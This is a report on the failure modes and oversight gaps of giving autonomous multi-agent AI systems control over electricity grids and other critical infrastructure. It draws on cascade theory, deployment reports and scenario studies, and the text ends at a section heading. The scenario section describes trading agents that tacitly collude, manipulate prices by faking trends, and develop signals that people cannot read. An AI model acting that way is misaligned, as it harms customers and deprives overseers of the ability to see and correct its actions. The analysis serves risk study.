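# Giving autonomous multi-agent AI systems control over planetary infrastructure: failure modes and oversight gaps

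## Planetary infrastructure, AI agents and degrees of authority

Planetary infrastructure means technical systems whose failure affects many countries, such as interconnected electricity grids, cloud and internet services, financial markets, aviation and satellites. Conventional automation already handles most of their minute-to-minute operation. In the last few years, utilities and researchers have begun to add AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to pursue a task over many steps and act through tools, accounts or equipment. The safety question is what could go wrong if operators gave teams of these agents authority over planetary infrastructure while people could only partly inspect how the agents reason and affect one another.

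Governments use a related term, critical infrastructure. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) follows European Union usage and defines it as physical or virtual assets essential to vital functions of society. The EU's 2022 directive lists eleven sectors, including energy, transport, finance and drinking water. Much critical infrastructure is local, and a town's waterworks can fail without affecting other countries. But Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and communications as hubs of escalation, because so many other sectors stop when they do. They are also very large. The US grid has about 3,000 utilities and over 2 million miles of power lines, in only three major regions, according to Brookings (2025).

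### One grid, four agents

An electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes the operators' job as managing the network's condition in real time and dispatching resources to meet demand. Dispatching means choosing which power stations and batteries run and how much power each supplies.

Suppose a region uses four agents to run its grid. One charges and discharges the batteries, one handles dispatch, one schedules maintenance and one trades electricity with neighbouring regions. On a hot evening, the maintenance agent finds a transformer running warm and schedules it to be out of service for the night. The dispatch agent plans to replace the lost capacity with battery power. But the trading agent sold that stored energy to a neighbour an hour earlier, and the battery agent is already discharging to deliver it. The region is now short of power,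 even though each agent did its own job competently.

The four agents form a multi-agent system, which is a set of agents that share an environment and affect one another. The term applies even if nobody designed them to cooperate, for example if different suppliers installed them in different years.

The agents' commands take effect through operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The controller that opens a utility's circuit breakers is operational technology, while the utility's billing database is part of its office systems. The same AI model can work with either kind of system, and its login determines its authority. It can only report if the login is limited to reading sensor data, but it becomes an operator if the login lets it open breakers.

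Opacity is the degree to which overseers cannot see or explain why a system acts as it does. An engineer who wanted to know why the batteries were empty that evening would need to know why at least three agents acted and in what order. According to an expert cited in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), most utilities would be unable to retrace the inputs, actions and reasons of even one AI system.

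### Fixed rules, learned controllers and language models

Reports of "AI running the grid" usually lump together technologies that fail in different ways. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) distinguishes automation that follows fixed rules to a predictable result from AI-driven systems that perform tasks independently. For infrastructure, it is useful to divide the AI-driven systems further, because they include two quite different kinds.

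Fixed-rule automation is the oldest and by far the most common form of automated control. A protective relay, for example, disconnects a line when the current exceeds a set value. The relay can do serious damage if the engineer chose the wrong value, but anyone with the manual can read the rule.

A learned controller gets its behaviour from data or trial and error instead of written rules. One example is software that adjusts a building's heating based on past temperatures and prices. Such a controller does one narrow job, often faster than a person could, but is least reliable in situations unlike anything in its training data.

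Agents built on language models work through text. They read a request, break it into steps, call other software and write up the outcome. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) explains that grid work suits them because a single procedure may require an operator to read a market manual, check live measurements, calculate power flows, compare the result with a thermal limit and write a report. The paper also explains that a language model can produce a dispatch plan that reads well but overloads a line, because the model learns to predict the next piece of text and nothing in that training enforces the laws of physics. It presents wrong numbers as confidently as right ones, so the operator cannot tell them apart without running the calculation again.

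Their remedy is to have the language model plan and explain, trusted engineering software do the arithmetic, and an automatic check (a safety gate) block any result that breaks a physical limit. *Large Language Models in Sensor-Driven Control Systems* similarly places language models in energy in a supervisory layer beside established protection and control. Researchers have begun to test such designs on simulated grids.

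Official definitions do not distinguish between the three technologies. New York's utility regulator opened an inquiry into AI in September 2026, and according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, its order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. That definition includes both a load forecast and an agent with access to switchgear, so a utility could truthfully report fifty AI systems without having given any of them control.

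### A scale of authority

The actions an agent may take without asking matter more than what its makers call it. Engineers have graded this kind of autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment through the levels carmakers use for automated driving. Four levels are enough for infrastructure, and the battery agent can operate at any of them.

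1. It advises. The agent recommends discharging at six o'clock, and a person who agrees gives the order.
2. It acts after approval. The agent prepares the command and sends it once a person has said yes. This is a human in the loop.
3. It acts under supervision. The agent sends the command by itself while a person watches and can intervene. This is a human on the loop.
4. It acts alone. Nobody watches as a matter of routine, and limits set beforehand are the only check.

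Sharma and Pursiainen call the difference between steps 2 and 3 the crucial distinction. At step 2 a person's approval is part of the decision, while at step 3 the person can only override it. If the supervisor is slow or distracted, a step-2 agent waits and a step-3 agent carries on. Sharma and Pursiainen also add the role of human in command, who sets goals and limits in advance. This role is compatible with every step, so a reader learns very little from "humans remain in command" about who approves what.

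*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, instead defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent involves the user only when it fails, meets a high-risk state or needs a sign-off, so most of its actions need no approval. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. The framework leaves open what happens after someone presses the switch, which is a hard question for a grid because "off" is not a safe state.

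A system's authority can vary with the kind of action and change during an event, so it would be a mistake to assign each system one fixed level. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) has a middle level at which the software carries out its own fault-handling plans without approval but must still submit plans for the mission as a whole. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) requires even a fully AI-controlled system to fall back to lower levels of automation after a fault, so that people can intervene in fine detail. This requirement assumes that there are still people who know how to do so.

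### What agents do on grids now

Chinese utilities have published the most concrete accounts. In Hangzhou, the local grid company built an "AI dispatcher" that its staff used through the heatwave of summer 2026. *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026), a report for the newspaper Zhejiang Daily, describes a typical use. When a substation is heading for overload, the shift leader types in the problem, and the system returns a load map and a plan for rerouting supply. People then issue the instructions, at least half an hour sooner than if they had worked out the plan by hand. This is step 1. But when the voltage dips briefly, the same system texts the likely cause to local repair staff without human approval, which is step 4, though for an action that can't hurt anyone. By the company's own figures, the system has tripled dispatch efficiency and raised supply capacity by 18.2%.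 The company plans to build a cluster of agents next.

The Yalong River project in Sichuan is closer to the four-agent example. Xinhua's *China unveils first AI operation model for large-scale clean energy base* (2026) reports that in July the hydropower company there launched a model that covers forecasting, dispatch, operations and market trading for a 10-gigawatt-class base of hydro, wind and solar plants. The Economic Information Daily's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026) adds that the model uses several cooperating agents, which adjust which generating units run as river flow, weather and demand change. The model also diagnoses faults. So one owner has already put dispatch, maintenance and trading into a single multi-agent design. People in the industry told the newspaper that humans would keep making the decisions, with AI assisting them, for a long time yet.

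Shenzhen is the hardest case to place on the scale. 科技日报's (Science and Technology Daily) *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026) describes a dispatch model that has been in service for a year and screens the 20,000 to 30,000 alarms reaching the city's distribution desk each day. Dispatchers used to watch about 750 signals a day and now watch fewer than 50. The model also checks switching orders in ten to twenty seconds, where a dispatcher needed about half an hour, and in 2026 it became part of the process that restores power automatically after a fault. The article does not specify who or what gives the final command in that process. Even the alarm screening, which counts as advice, gives the model some authority, because a dispatcher cannot act on an alarm that the model has removed.

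The number of AI agents a company deploys is a poor measure of their authority. ECNS's *China Energy deploys 100+ AI agents across industrial chain, boosting productivity* (2026) repeats a state-owned company's figures of more than 100 agents, 41 of them in power generation, and a 91.8% cut in daily manual tasks at one coal-fired plant. These figures don't show how many of the agents can operate equipment.

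American utilities are more cautious, or at least disclose less. Wilden finds them using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs. Utility Dive reports that Santee Cooper, a public utility in South Carolina, said it would use agents to execute multi-step processes autonomously while people remained accountable, but declined to say which processes. Other work is still preparatory. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing aids for grid operators in its own operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The research institute EPRI has gathered more than 25 organisations, including the grid operators PJM and MISO, to write a framework of autonomy levels and guardrails, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. Since the industry is still defining levels of autonomy,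 it has probably not given AI systems much of it.

At least one line of AI agents is intended for water plants. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* describes five agents for power and water plants, due in autumn 2026, that monitor equipment in the background, sort alarms and recommend repairs. Based on the manufacturer's description, they stay at step 1.

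| System | Conventional automation and its step | AI documented in 2025 and 2026 and its step |
|---|---|---|
| Grids | Relays cut off faults alone (4). Frequency control adjusts generators under supervision (3). | Forecasts, alarm screening and switching plans (1). Text alerts in Hangzhou (4). Fault restoration in Shenzhen (unclear). |
| Cloud services | Software shifts traffic away from failed machines alone (4). | Emerald AI's software turns utilities' requests into power targets for data centres and coordinates approved actions. It directly controls neither side's operations, its maker told Utility Dive (1 or 2, on that account). |
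| Markets | Exchanges match orders and halt trading at set limits alone (4). Trading algorithms run under supervision (3). | Robots guard and monitor bank premises, as Sharma and Pursiainen report (3). |
| Aviation | Autopilots fly under supervision (3). Collision alarms advise pilots (1). | Drones inspect infrastructure from the air, in Sharma and Pursiainen's survey (mostly 3). |
| Water | Controllers run pumps and chemical dosing under supervision (3). | Emerson's agents monitor and recommend, as Automation World reports (1). |

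The right-hand entries for markets and aviation are about robots, which are Sharma and Pursiainen's subject, and the cloud entry is about electricity use. None of these entries shows whether trading firms, cloud companies or airlines use language-model agents, or how much authority any such agents have.

None of these accounts, the latest from October 2026, shows a utility or grid operator handing control of a grid to agents built on language models. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, cites a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation anywhere. That judgement depends on the definition, since Feng and colleagues put two research systems at their top level of autonomy. The lack of published cases is also weak evidence that there are none. New York's regulators wrote that the extent of AI in their utilities' operations "remains unclear", and ordered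 a complete inventory.

### The case for delegation

The usual reason for giving AI systems more authority is speed. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a grid that increasingly operates by the second, faster than its human operators can respond. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation where people are physically too slow, as in balancing load within milliseconds. This is a good argument for relays and learned controllers, but a poor one for language-model agents if Shenzhen's needs ten seconds or more to check one switching order. Such agents speed up planning, as in Hangzhou's half-hour, and a person can still approve the plan.

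The complexity of the grid is likewise no reason for operators to hand their decisions to AI. In a speech reported in POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory counts some 50 million transformers and 7 million miles of wire in the US system. He says that operators examine only a handful of the billions of plausible scenarios, and that trained models could finish in minutes connection studies that now take months or years. If he is right about all of it, operators would have far better advice for making those decisions themselves.

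Utilities and vendors base their staffing argument on workload. No dispatcher can sift 30,000 alarms a day with care, and a tired one who misses the important alarm is a poor safeguard. Hangzhou's shift leader compared the days of record demand to fighting a battle. Reducing this workload could improve human control, but it could also leave so few people on shift that step 2 becomes step 3 without anyone deciding it should.

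The need for delegation comes from the number of small devices. Batteries, car chargers and air conditioners can each raise or lower demand a little, and a grid with much wind and sun needs them to do it together. The grid also has its own connected equipment, and China Southern Power Grid (2026) says it designed an operating system to manage hundreds of millions of power-sector devices. Nobody can approve each adjustment. According to Science and Technology Daily, a forecast of overload in Shenzhen immediately triggers a request to companies that pool small devices, which then decide how to respond. People can set the limits and the prices, but the individual actions have to happen at step 3 or 4.

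The benefits are uneven. RAND researchers modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe and found that software trimming the energy use of commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and lowered average costs by about 10%. Software that moved demand to cheaper hours improved reserves but barely changed prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. In thousands of grid simulations for a separate RAND working paper, performance began to decline as more operators acquired AI, because the other operators could not make sense of the AI users' unexpected moves.

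Supporters of delegation mostly want it in stages. *Agentic AI systems in electrical power systems engineering* advises starting with human approval and relaxing that requirement only after field tests. A team at South China University of Technology has a three-stage plan, which 朱 (2026) reports for China Science Daily in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*. The plan would begin with specialist agents for forecasting and emergencies, extend them to the load, generation, security and market desks, and finish with a hierarchy of agents that runs dispatch from end to end under human supervision. The last stage is the four-agent grid at step 3, and the team's longer-term vision is a grid that runs itself.

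### What could count as evidence

AI agents have not yet been given control of planetary infrastructure, so the case has to rest on indirect evidence. Theory can identify the conditions under which a local failure spreads, but not the odds that a particular grid meets them. Scenarios and expert surveys can reveal paths to disaster that designers had missed, but they record what informed people believe, which may be wrong. Only simulation lets researchers repeat the same heatwave with and without agents, and its results hold for the real grid only to the extent that the model resembles it.

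Outages of existing automation provide evidence of real damage, recovery times and control-room confusion, which simulations lack. Most involve systems that follow fixed rules, so only the lessons about coupling between systems and the speed of events carry over to agents. Incidents in which agents exceeded their limits involve the right technology, but usually outside critical infrastructure. They prove that a behaviour can occur, but not how often it would. Research on opacity can measure how much of an agent's reasoning an overseer can recover. Studies of people who supervise machines, such as pilots and plant operators, bear directly on steps 2 and 3 because they measure whether supervisors catch the errors they are supposed to catch.

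## Theory: how a failure spreads through coupled systems

In a cascading failure, each part that fails passes load or bad information to the next. Physicists and engineers have studied cascades for decades, mostly with models small enough to work through on paper. Of the mechanisms below, load redistribution and interdependence exist in any grid, with or without AI. Overcorrection and common-cause failure deserve more attention as AI agents arrive, because both get worse when operators install many copies of the same controller.

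### Load redistribution

Suppose five power lines each carry 80 MW into a city, and each has a limit of 95 MW. One line trips, which means its protection disconnects it. The city still draws 400 MW, so the other four lines must carry 100 MW each. This exceeds their limit, so they trip too and the city loses power. If the limit were 105 MW, the four lines could carry the load until a crew repaired the fifth. Engineers call a grid N-1 stable if it can lose any single line and keep every other line within its limit. This grid is N-1 stable with the 105 MW limit but not with the 95 MW limit.

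*Robustness of power systems under a democratic fiber bundle-like model* (Yağan, 2015) gives the general rule for lines that share a lost load equally. If every line carries the same load and can take a fraction α more, the system survives the loss of up to α/(1+α) of its lines. This critical share is 15.8% for the 95 MW limit and 23.8% for the 105 MW limit, so losing one line in five (20%) exceeds the first but not the second. A loss above the critical share makes every remaining line fail, while a smaller loss causes no further failures. A grid's past record is therefore a poor guide to its resilience, because a grid that has survived many faults may collapse after one that is only slightly larger.

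A cost-cutting optimiser would use up this spare capacity. With a limit of 105 MW per line, the city is safe as long as each of the five lines normally carries no more than 84 MW, because if one trips, the other four must carry 105 MW each. An agent that raises the normal flow to 85 MW breaks no limit, and nothing looks wrong until one line trips and the other four overload and trip too. Hangzhou's grid company credits its AI dispatcher with extra supply capacity. If any of that comes from loading existing lines more heavily, it reduces this margin.

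The distribution of spare capacity also matters. Suppose the five lines carry 20, 80, 80, 80 and 140 MW, and each can take 30% more. If one of the 80 MW lines trips, the other four pick up 20 MW each. The smallest line has only 6 MW to spare, so it trips too, and its load then overloads the rest. If the same 120 MW of spare capacity were split equally, with 24 MW for each line, the four remaining lines would hold. Zhang and Yağan (2016) prove in *Optimizing the robustness of electrical power systems against cascading failures* that this equal split is the best defence against random failures in their model, although modellers commonly assume a fixed percentage. Losing the 140 MW line would still black out the city under either design.

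Real grids have many routes, so the effect of a failure depends on the layout. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, simulated networks in which traffic takes the shortest route and each point can handle a fixed percentage more than its usual traffic. Removing a random point usually did little. But when they removed one of the busiest points from a network of about 5,000 with 20% spare capacity, more than 3,000 others failed or lost their connection. On a map of the western US grid, removing one heavily loaded point cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even when every point had twice the capacity it normally needed.

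Electricity, however, divides among all the available paths rather than taking only the shortest, so the next line to overload may be far from the first. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared map-based measures with a model of actual power flows for 40 areas of the eastern US grid. The flow model confirmed that busy substations matter most. Removing the ten busiest caused an average blackout of 72%, against 20% for ten random ones. But the map-based measures were a poor guide to individual failures. Some failures that left the average substation with a path to more than 90% of the generators still caused very large blackouts. An agent that judged a switching plan from the network diagram alone could easily miss such a failure.

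Even a correct calculation of the flows can miss a cascade if it covers only the flows after they settle. Schäfer, Witthaut and colleagues (2017) modelled the moments just after a line fails, when power swings back and forth before settling, in *Dynamically induced cascading failures in supply networks*. One of their examples has two generators, three consumers and seven lines. After one line fails, the usual steady-state calculation puts every other line within its limit. In the full simulation, a swing overloads a second line about one second later, and the cascade then disconnects the entire network. The city's four surviving lines could likewise swing past 105 MW before settling at a safe 100 MW. A safety gate that checked only the final flows would approve a switching action that caused such a swing.

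### Interdependence

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. The standard model of this mutual need comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, a preprint that became a *Nature* paper in 2010. It has two networks of equal size with random links, for example power stations and control computers. Each station depends on one computer, and that computer depends on the same station. Either of them works only if its partner works and it still has a path to the main cluster of its own network. A cascade then goes back and forth:

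1. Some stations fail. Others lose their path to the main grid and stop as well.
2. The computers that relied on all these stations lose power. Their loss splits the control network, and the computers outside its main cluster stop working.
3. The stations that relied on those computers shut down, which splits the grid further.
4. The process repeats until a round causes no new failures.

Let d be the average number of links per node and p the share of nodes that survive the initial failure. A single random network keeps a main cluster as long as p is greater than 1/d, while the pair needs p to be greater than 2.4554/d. (The preprint's abstract gives 2.445, but its derivation and a later review, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), give 2.4554.) With four links per node, a single network keeps its main cluster until it has lost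 75% of its nodes, while the pair collapses at about 39%.

The collapse is also abrupt, and the reason is visible in the equations. Let S be the share of nodes still working at the end. The model's equations reduce to these:

- Single network: S = p(1 − e^(−dS))
- Two interdependent networks: S = p(1 − e^(−dS))²

The bracket is the chance that a node has a link to the surviving cluster. The pair's equation squares this chance because a node and its partner both need such a link. When S is small, the bracket is roughly dS, so a single network can shrink smoothly towards nothing. But squaring a small number makes it much smaller, so a small cluster in the pair can't sustain itself, and the pair ends up with either a large cluster or none. With four links per node, an initial loss of 38% leaves 37% of the pair working, and a loss of 39% leaves nothing. A single network would still have 54% of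 its nodes working after the same loss.

The timing of a collapse could also lead a supervisor to conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that the worst was over. Havlin and colleagues show simulations of paired networks of 128,000 nodes that start just past the threshold. The surviving cluster stays almost the same size for many rounds and then suddenly vanishes.

These numbers don't transfer directly to a real grid. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) describes two neighbouring grids in the southeastern US, one of which averages only 2.40 links per node. At that average, the formula requires p to be greater than 1, which means this grid and an equally sparse control network would have collapsed before anything failed, but in reality the grid works. The model assumes a random layout, which this grid doesn't have, and a strict one-to-one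 dependence, which is harsher than normal engineering practice.

In Havlin and colleagues' review, the collapse is abrupt when 80% of nodes depend on the other network and gradual when only 10% do. Emergency power for control computers is the obvious way to reduce that dependence.

In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) go further and find that coupling usually helps. They attached a communication network to a model of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes and realistic power flows, and knocked out 5% of the nodes at random. The communication network let a control centre see overloaded lines and cut supply or demand before the lines failed. The more nodes it reached, the more demand the grid could still serve. This held even when local blackouts could disable the communication equipment. Coupling did harm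 only in a version where generators and customers shut down as soon as their communication node failed, which the paper describes as far from industry standards.

The disagreement is therefore about what a power station or battery does when its controller stops responding. If a battery falls back on simple local rules when its agent crashes, the agent is probably a net benefit, as in Korkali's usual case. If the battery can't run without the agent, the region's system is closer to Buldyrev's model.

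Links between neighbouring grids also have mixed effects. In Brummitt and colleagues' model, each node sheds its load onto its neighbours when it reaches capacity. Raising the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance of a large cascade in a network by 70%, because the neighbour absorbed some of the excess. Further links made large cascades more likely again, and the extra links also made the biggest cascades across the two networks combined larger. An agent that correctly chose the best number of links for its own grid could therefore increase the danger to the connected grids as a whole.

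### Controllers that overcorrect together

Suppose a region has 100 MW more supply than demand. Each of N battery agents detects the surplus and corrects a fraction k of it, as though no other agent were responding. Together they correct Nk times the surplus, so the next imbalance is (1 − Nk) times the last. The table uses k = 0.3, and negative numbers are shortages.

| Round | Imbalance with five agents (MW) | Imbalance with eight agents (MW) |
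|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −50 | −140 |
| 2 | 25 | 196 |
| 3 | −12.5 | −274 |

If N agents each correct a fraction k of the imbalance at a time, the imbalance shrinks only if Nk is less than 2. At k = 0.3, it shrinks with six agents but grows with seven. None of the agents is faulty. Correcting 30% at a time is cautious, and any of them would pass a test on its own. A pilot project with five would also go well, which is worrying because utilities usually try out equipment in small numbers first.

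The problem arises because the agents act at the same moment on the same reading. If the eight agents took turns, and each saw what the previous one had left, the first round would reduce 100 MW to about 6 MW (100 × 0.7⁸). Smaller corrections also work, but an agent can choose the right size only if it knows how many others are responding, which agents from different suppliers may not know.

Economists found the same problem in markets long ago. In a classic model, several firms sell the same good, and each sets its output on the assumption that the others will repeat theirs. *Dynamics and Stability in Retail Competition* (2015) reports that three such firms oscillate forever and that four or more are unstable. The arithmetic is close to that of the batteries. If n firms all start by producing slightly more than the equilibrium amount, each then sets its output below equilibrium by half the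 others' combined excess, so the next error is −(n − 1)/2 times the last. That factor is −1 for three firms and −1.5 for four.

Simulations of electricity customers show a version of this with more realistic behaviour. Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022), in *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*, modelled households that use local storage to shift their demand when the price changes. The households moved their demand to cheaper times, as intended, but they did so together, which created extreme peaks that could threaten the grid. *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (2017) argues that appliances acting only in their own interest are safe only up to a certain number, and warns that batteries may start to charge and discharge in step.

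Large numbers of independent controllers can also make a system more stable. The frequency of a grid's alternating current falls when power is short and rises when there is too much, so any device can measure the imbalance at its own socket. *How Decentral Smart Grid Control limits non-Gaussian power grid frequency fluctuations* (2021) analyses a scheme in which prices follow the frequency and customers adjust their use in response, and finds that this damps the swings. This case corresponds to the region of the formula where Nk is small and everyone responds promptly.

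Delay can make an otherwise good control design unstable. *Primary frequency regulation with load-side participation* (2016) compares two ways of making customers' equipment respond to grid frequency. With a delay of 0.05 seconds, only one stayed stable. Language-model agents take far longer than that to respond, so conventional controls would still have to make the fast corrections.

### Common-cause failure

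Engineers often guard against a faulty part by installing spares. Suppose three agents each check every command, and each misses 1% of the dangerous ones. A dangerous command gets through only if all three miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 10% of each agent's errors have a cause that affects all three. A common-cause failure is the simultaneous failure of supposedly independent parts because they share a flaw, a supplier, a model or a data source. Write q for each agent's error rate and β for the shared portion:

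P(all three fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)³

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared term is 0.001 and the independent term is less than one in a million. So the probability that all three agents fail together is about one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than the first calculation gave. A fourth agent would barely change this, because it would share the same flaw. Cutting the shared portion from 10% to 1% would lower the probability to about one in ten thousand.

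The 10% is an illustration. The real portion depends on what the agents have in common. Agents built on one language model have a lot in common, including their training, often their instructions, and updates that reach them all on the same night. Using different models helps less if they all read the same faulty sensor. The same is true of a safety gate that shares its data with the agent it checks.

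Common causes also undermine the other protections. The city with 105 MW lines can survive the loss of any one line. But if the same software error trips two at once, the remaining three have to carry 133 MW each, which is more than they can handle, so meeting the N-1 standard doesn't protect the city. Common causes make overcorrection worse too. Human dispatchers in eight control rooms would probably notice a surplus at different times and respond differently, but eight copies of one agent may well respond identically and simultaneously.

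### Normal accidents and their critics

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow attributed accidents of this kind to two properties of a system. Its interactions are complex if parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't readily see. Its coupling is tight if one step follows another quickly, with little slack for anyone to stop and improvise. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually suffer an accident in which several small failures combine, however hard everyone tries to be safe. He called such accidents normal because they come from the way the system is built. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add more parts that can interact.

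The four-agent grid has both properties. Each agent's decision was sensible, but no supervisor could see how the decisions interacted, and there was very little time to find out.

Perrow thought that organisations would struggle to manage such systems because the two properties require opposite kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central command and drilled procedures, since there is no time for debate, while complex interaction requires people on the spot who are free to work out what is happening.

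Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations manage both. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which have far fewer disasters than Perrow's theory would suggest, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, rank decides routine matters, but in an emergency authority can pass to whoever knows most about the problem. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes without fear of punishment.

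The evidence doesn't settle the argument. An installation with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without one, so a good record over a few decades is weak evidence of safety. But no record, however long, could disprove Perrow's theory, because he gave no date by which the accident must happen. His two properties are more useful for deciding where to look for risk than for forecasting accidents.

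Even if the Berkeley researchers are right about carriers, their findings apply poorly to teams of agents. The reliability they found depends on experienced people who know the equipment and one another. A utility could copy the double-checking by installing more agents, but the common-cause calculation shows that this may add little reliability. The utility would also need staff with enough practice to take over, and delegation tends to remove the daily work that provides it.

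### Operators, protection devices and agents that adapt

All these models simplify the grid heavily. According to Hines and colleagues, a perfect model of cascading failure would have to include the motion of the generators, protective relays, the full equations for power flow and the behaviour of operators under stress, and every existing model simplifies these to some extent. The simplifications don't all bias the results in the same direction.

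Leaving out emergency disconnection makes the models too pessimistic. When the first city lost a line, its other four lines could carry 380 MW, but demand was 400 MW. If an automatic device or an operator had cut off 20 MW of demand in time, the other 95% would have kept its power. The model doesn't include this step, so everyone loses power. On the other hand, a relay with a wrong setting can disconnect a healthy line, and an operator with a misleading screen can switch off the wrong equipment. The equal-sharing model leaves out both errors, because its lines fail only from the first fault or an overload.

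Agents that learn are even harder to account for, because the overcorrection formula assumes that k never changes. Suppose each of the eight agents halves k whenever the imbalance switches between surplus and shortage. The imbalance then goes from 100 MW to −140, 28 and 11, shrinking toward zero. But suppose the agents instead treat a larger imbalance as a sign that they corrected too little, and raise k from 0.3 to 0.4. The second round then produces a surplus of 308 MW instead of 196. Both rules might look reasonable to an engineer testing one agent at a time. A supplier could also replace one with the other in a routine update, and the utility might not learn of the change until the next large imbalance.

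## Scenario studies and expert surveys

A scenario study describes a system that nobody has built yet and works out, step by step, how it could fail. It can cover behaviour that the equations for cascading failure leave out, such as agents bluffing, copying one another or reacting to the news, but nobody can check the steps by calculation.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), written at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, presents such a scenario for electricity. It starts from abilities that researchers had already reported in trading software and learning agents. It then assumes that agents with these abilities work throughout a future grid, and examines what could follow from their interactions.

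### A grid with agents at every level

The grid in the scenario has four levels:

1. In each home, agents run the appliances, solar panels and battery. A home energy manager coordinates them to keep bills low and the house comfortable.
2. An aggregator agent pools many homes into a virtual power plant, which sells their combined power and flexibility on the wholesale market.
3. In the national network, agents forecast supply and demand, relieve overloaded lines and allocate reserves.
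4. Across borders, agents trade electricity between countries and help to keep the frequency stable.

The scenario assumes there are agents in the national network, which human operators run today. Some homeowners sell electricity through a virtual power plant, while others let their own agent trade on an open market. All their electricity flows through one connected network, regardless of their contracts.

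### Herding, collusion and chaotic markets

Herding means that traders copy one another instead of judging what something is worth. In the scenario it starts with a small piece of news:

1. A forecast or announcement pushes a measure of market sentiment past a threshold.
2. Trading agents that follow this measure buy electricity, and the price rises slightly.
3. Other agents and some human traders buy because the price is rising.
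4. Trade media report the rise, which improves sentiment and brings in more buyers.

The price drifts away from the cost of generating power. It then crashes when a large power station fails, the weather changes or early buyers take their profits.

How dangerous this loop is depends on how strongly buyers respond to rising prices. Suppose every 1% rise attracts buyers who push the price up by another r%. If r is 0.5, an initial rise of 1% grows to 2% and stops. If r is 0.9, it grows to 10%. If r is 1 or more, the rise continues until traders run out of money or change their strategy. Darius and colleagues don't estimate r. They claim only that a brief spell of imitation could be dangerous, not that agents would follow prices blindly forever.

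Their evidence for herding is indirect. They cite the 2010 flash crash and a study of herding during crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic, but that study covered shares in energy companies, not electricity. Their example of a trigger for buying, a forecast of plentiful renewable power, is also odd because plentiful power should make electricity cheaper. A forecast of shortage would be a more plausible reason to buy.

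Tacit collusion occurs when competitors keep prices high without agreeing to. In the scenario, company A's agent raises its price a little. Company B's agent detects the change and raises its own price, which shows A's agent that the increase was profitable. Both then repeat the process.

An agent that learns from repeated rounds could settle on matching a rival's high price, even if nobody had instructed it to collude, because undercutting can earn less over time. Suppose companies A and B share a market of 200 MWh an hour, their power costs €40 per MWh and the usual price is €50. If both charge €60, each sells 100 MWh and earns €2,000 an hour. If B's agent cut its price to €59, B would sell all 200 MWh and earn €3,800 in the first hour, but if A then returned to €50, both would go back to earning €1,000 an hour. Over three hours, B would earn €5,800 by undercutting and €6,000 by matching.

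There is more evidence for collusion than for herding. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation of competing car-charging companies in which learning agents scored 0.14 to 0.45 on an index of tacit collusion, and describe this as moderate. They also cite the US Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleges that landlords shared sensitive data through one supplier. Even if true, this doesn't show that separately built agents would learn to collude.

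The third pattern needs three kinds of trading agent. Herding agents follow the trend, and contrarian agents sell when the price is well above the underlying value and buy when it is well below. Manipulative agents make small purchases to fake the start of a trend, wait for the herding agents to push the price up, and sell at the top. Contrarians alone would steady the market. With all three, Darius and colleagues expect bubbles of unpredictable size to form and burst continually. The market would be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start would lead to completely different outcomes, so nobody could forecast the next bubble. But they infer this from other systems with competing feedbacks and did not simulate the market, so the same mix of agents might instead produce regular cycles or very little movement.

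None of the three chains includes a step from price to physical failure. Consistently high prices hurt customers, but they don't overload power lines. The demand peaks that Han and colleagues simulated suggest one possible link. If a price crash led home batteries to charge at the same time, the resulting peak could cause problems on the grid. The detailed route to a blackout that Darius and colleagues describe depends instead on agents developing signals that people cannot read.

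### Safe agents in an unsafe system

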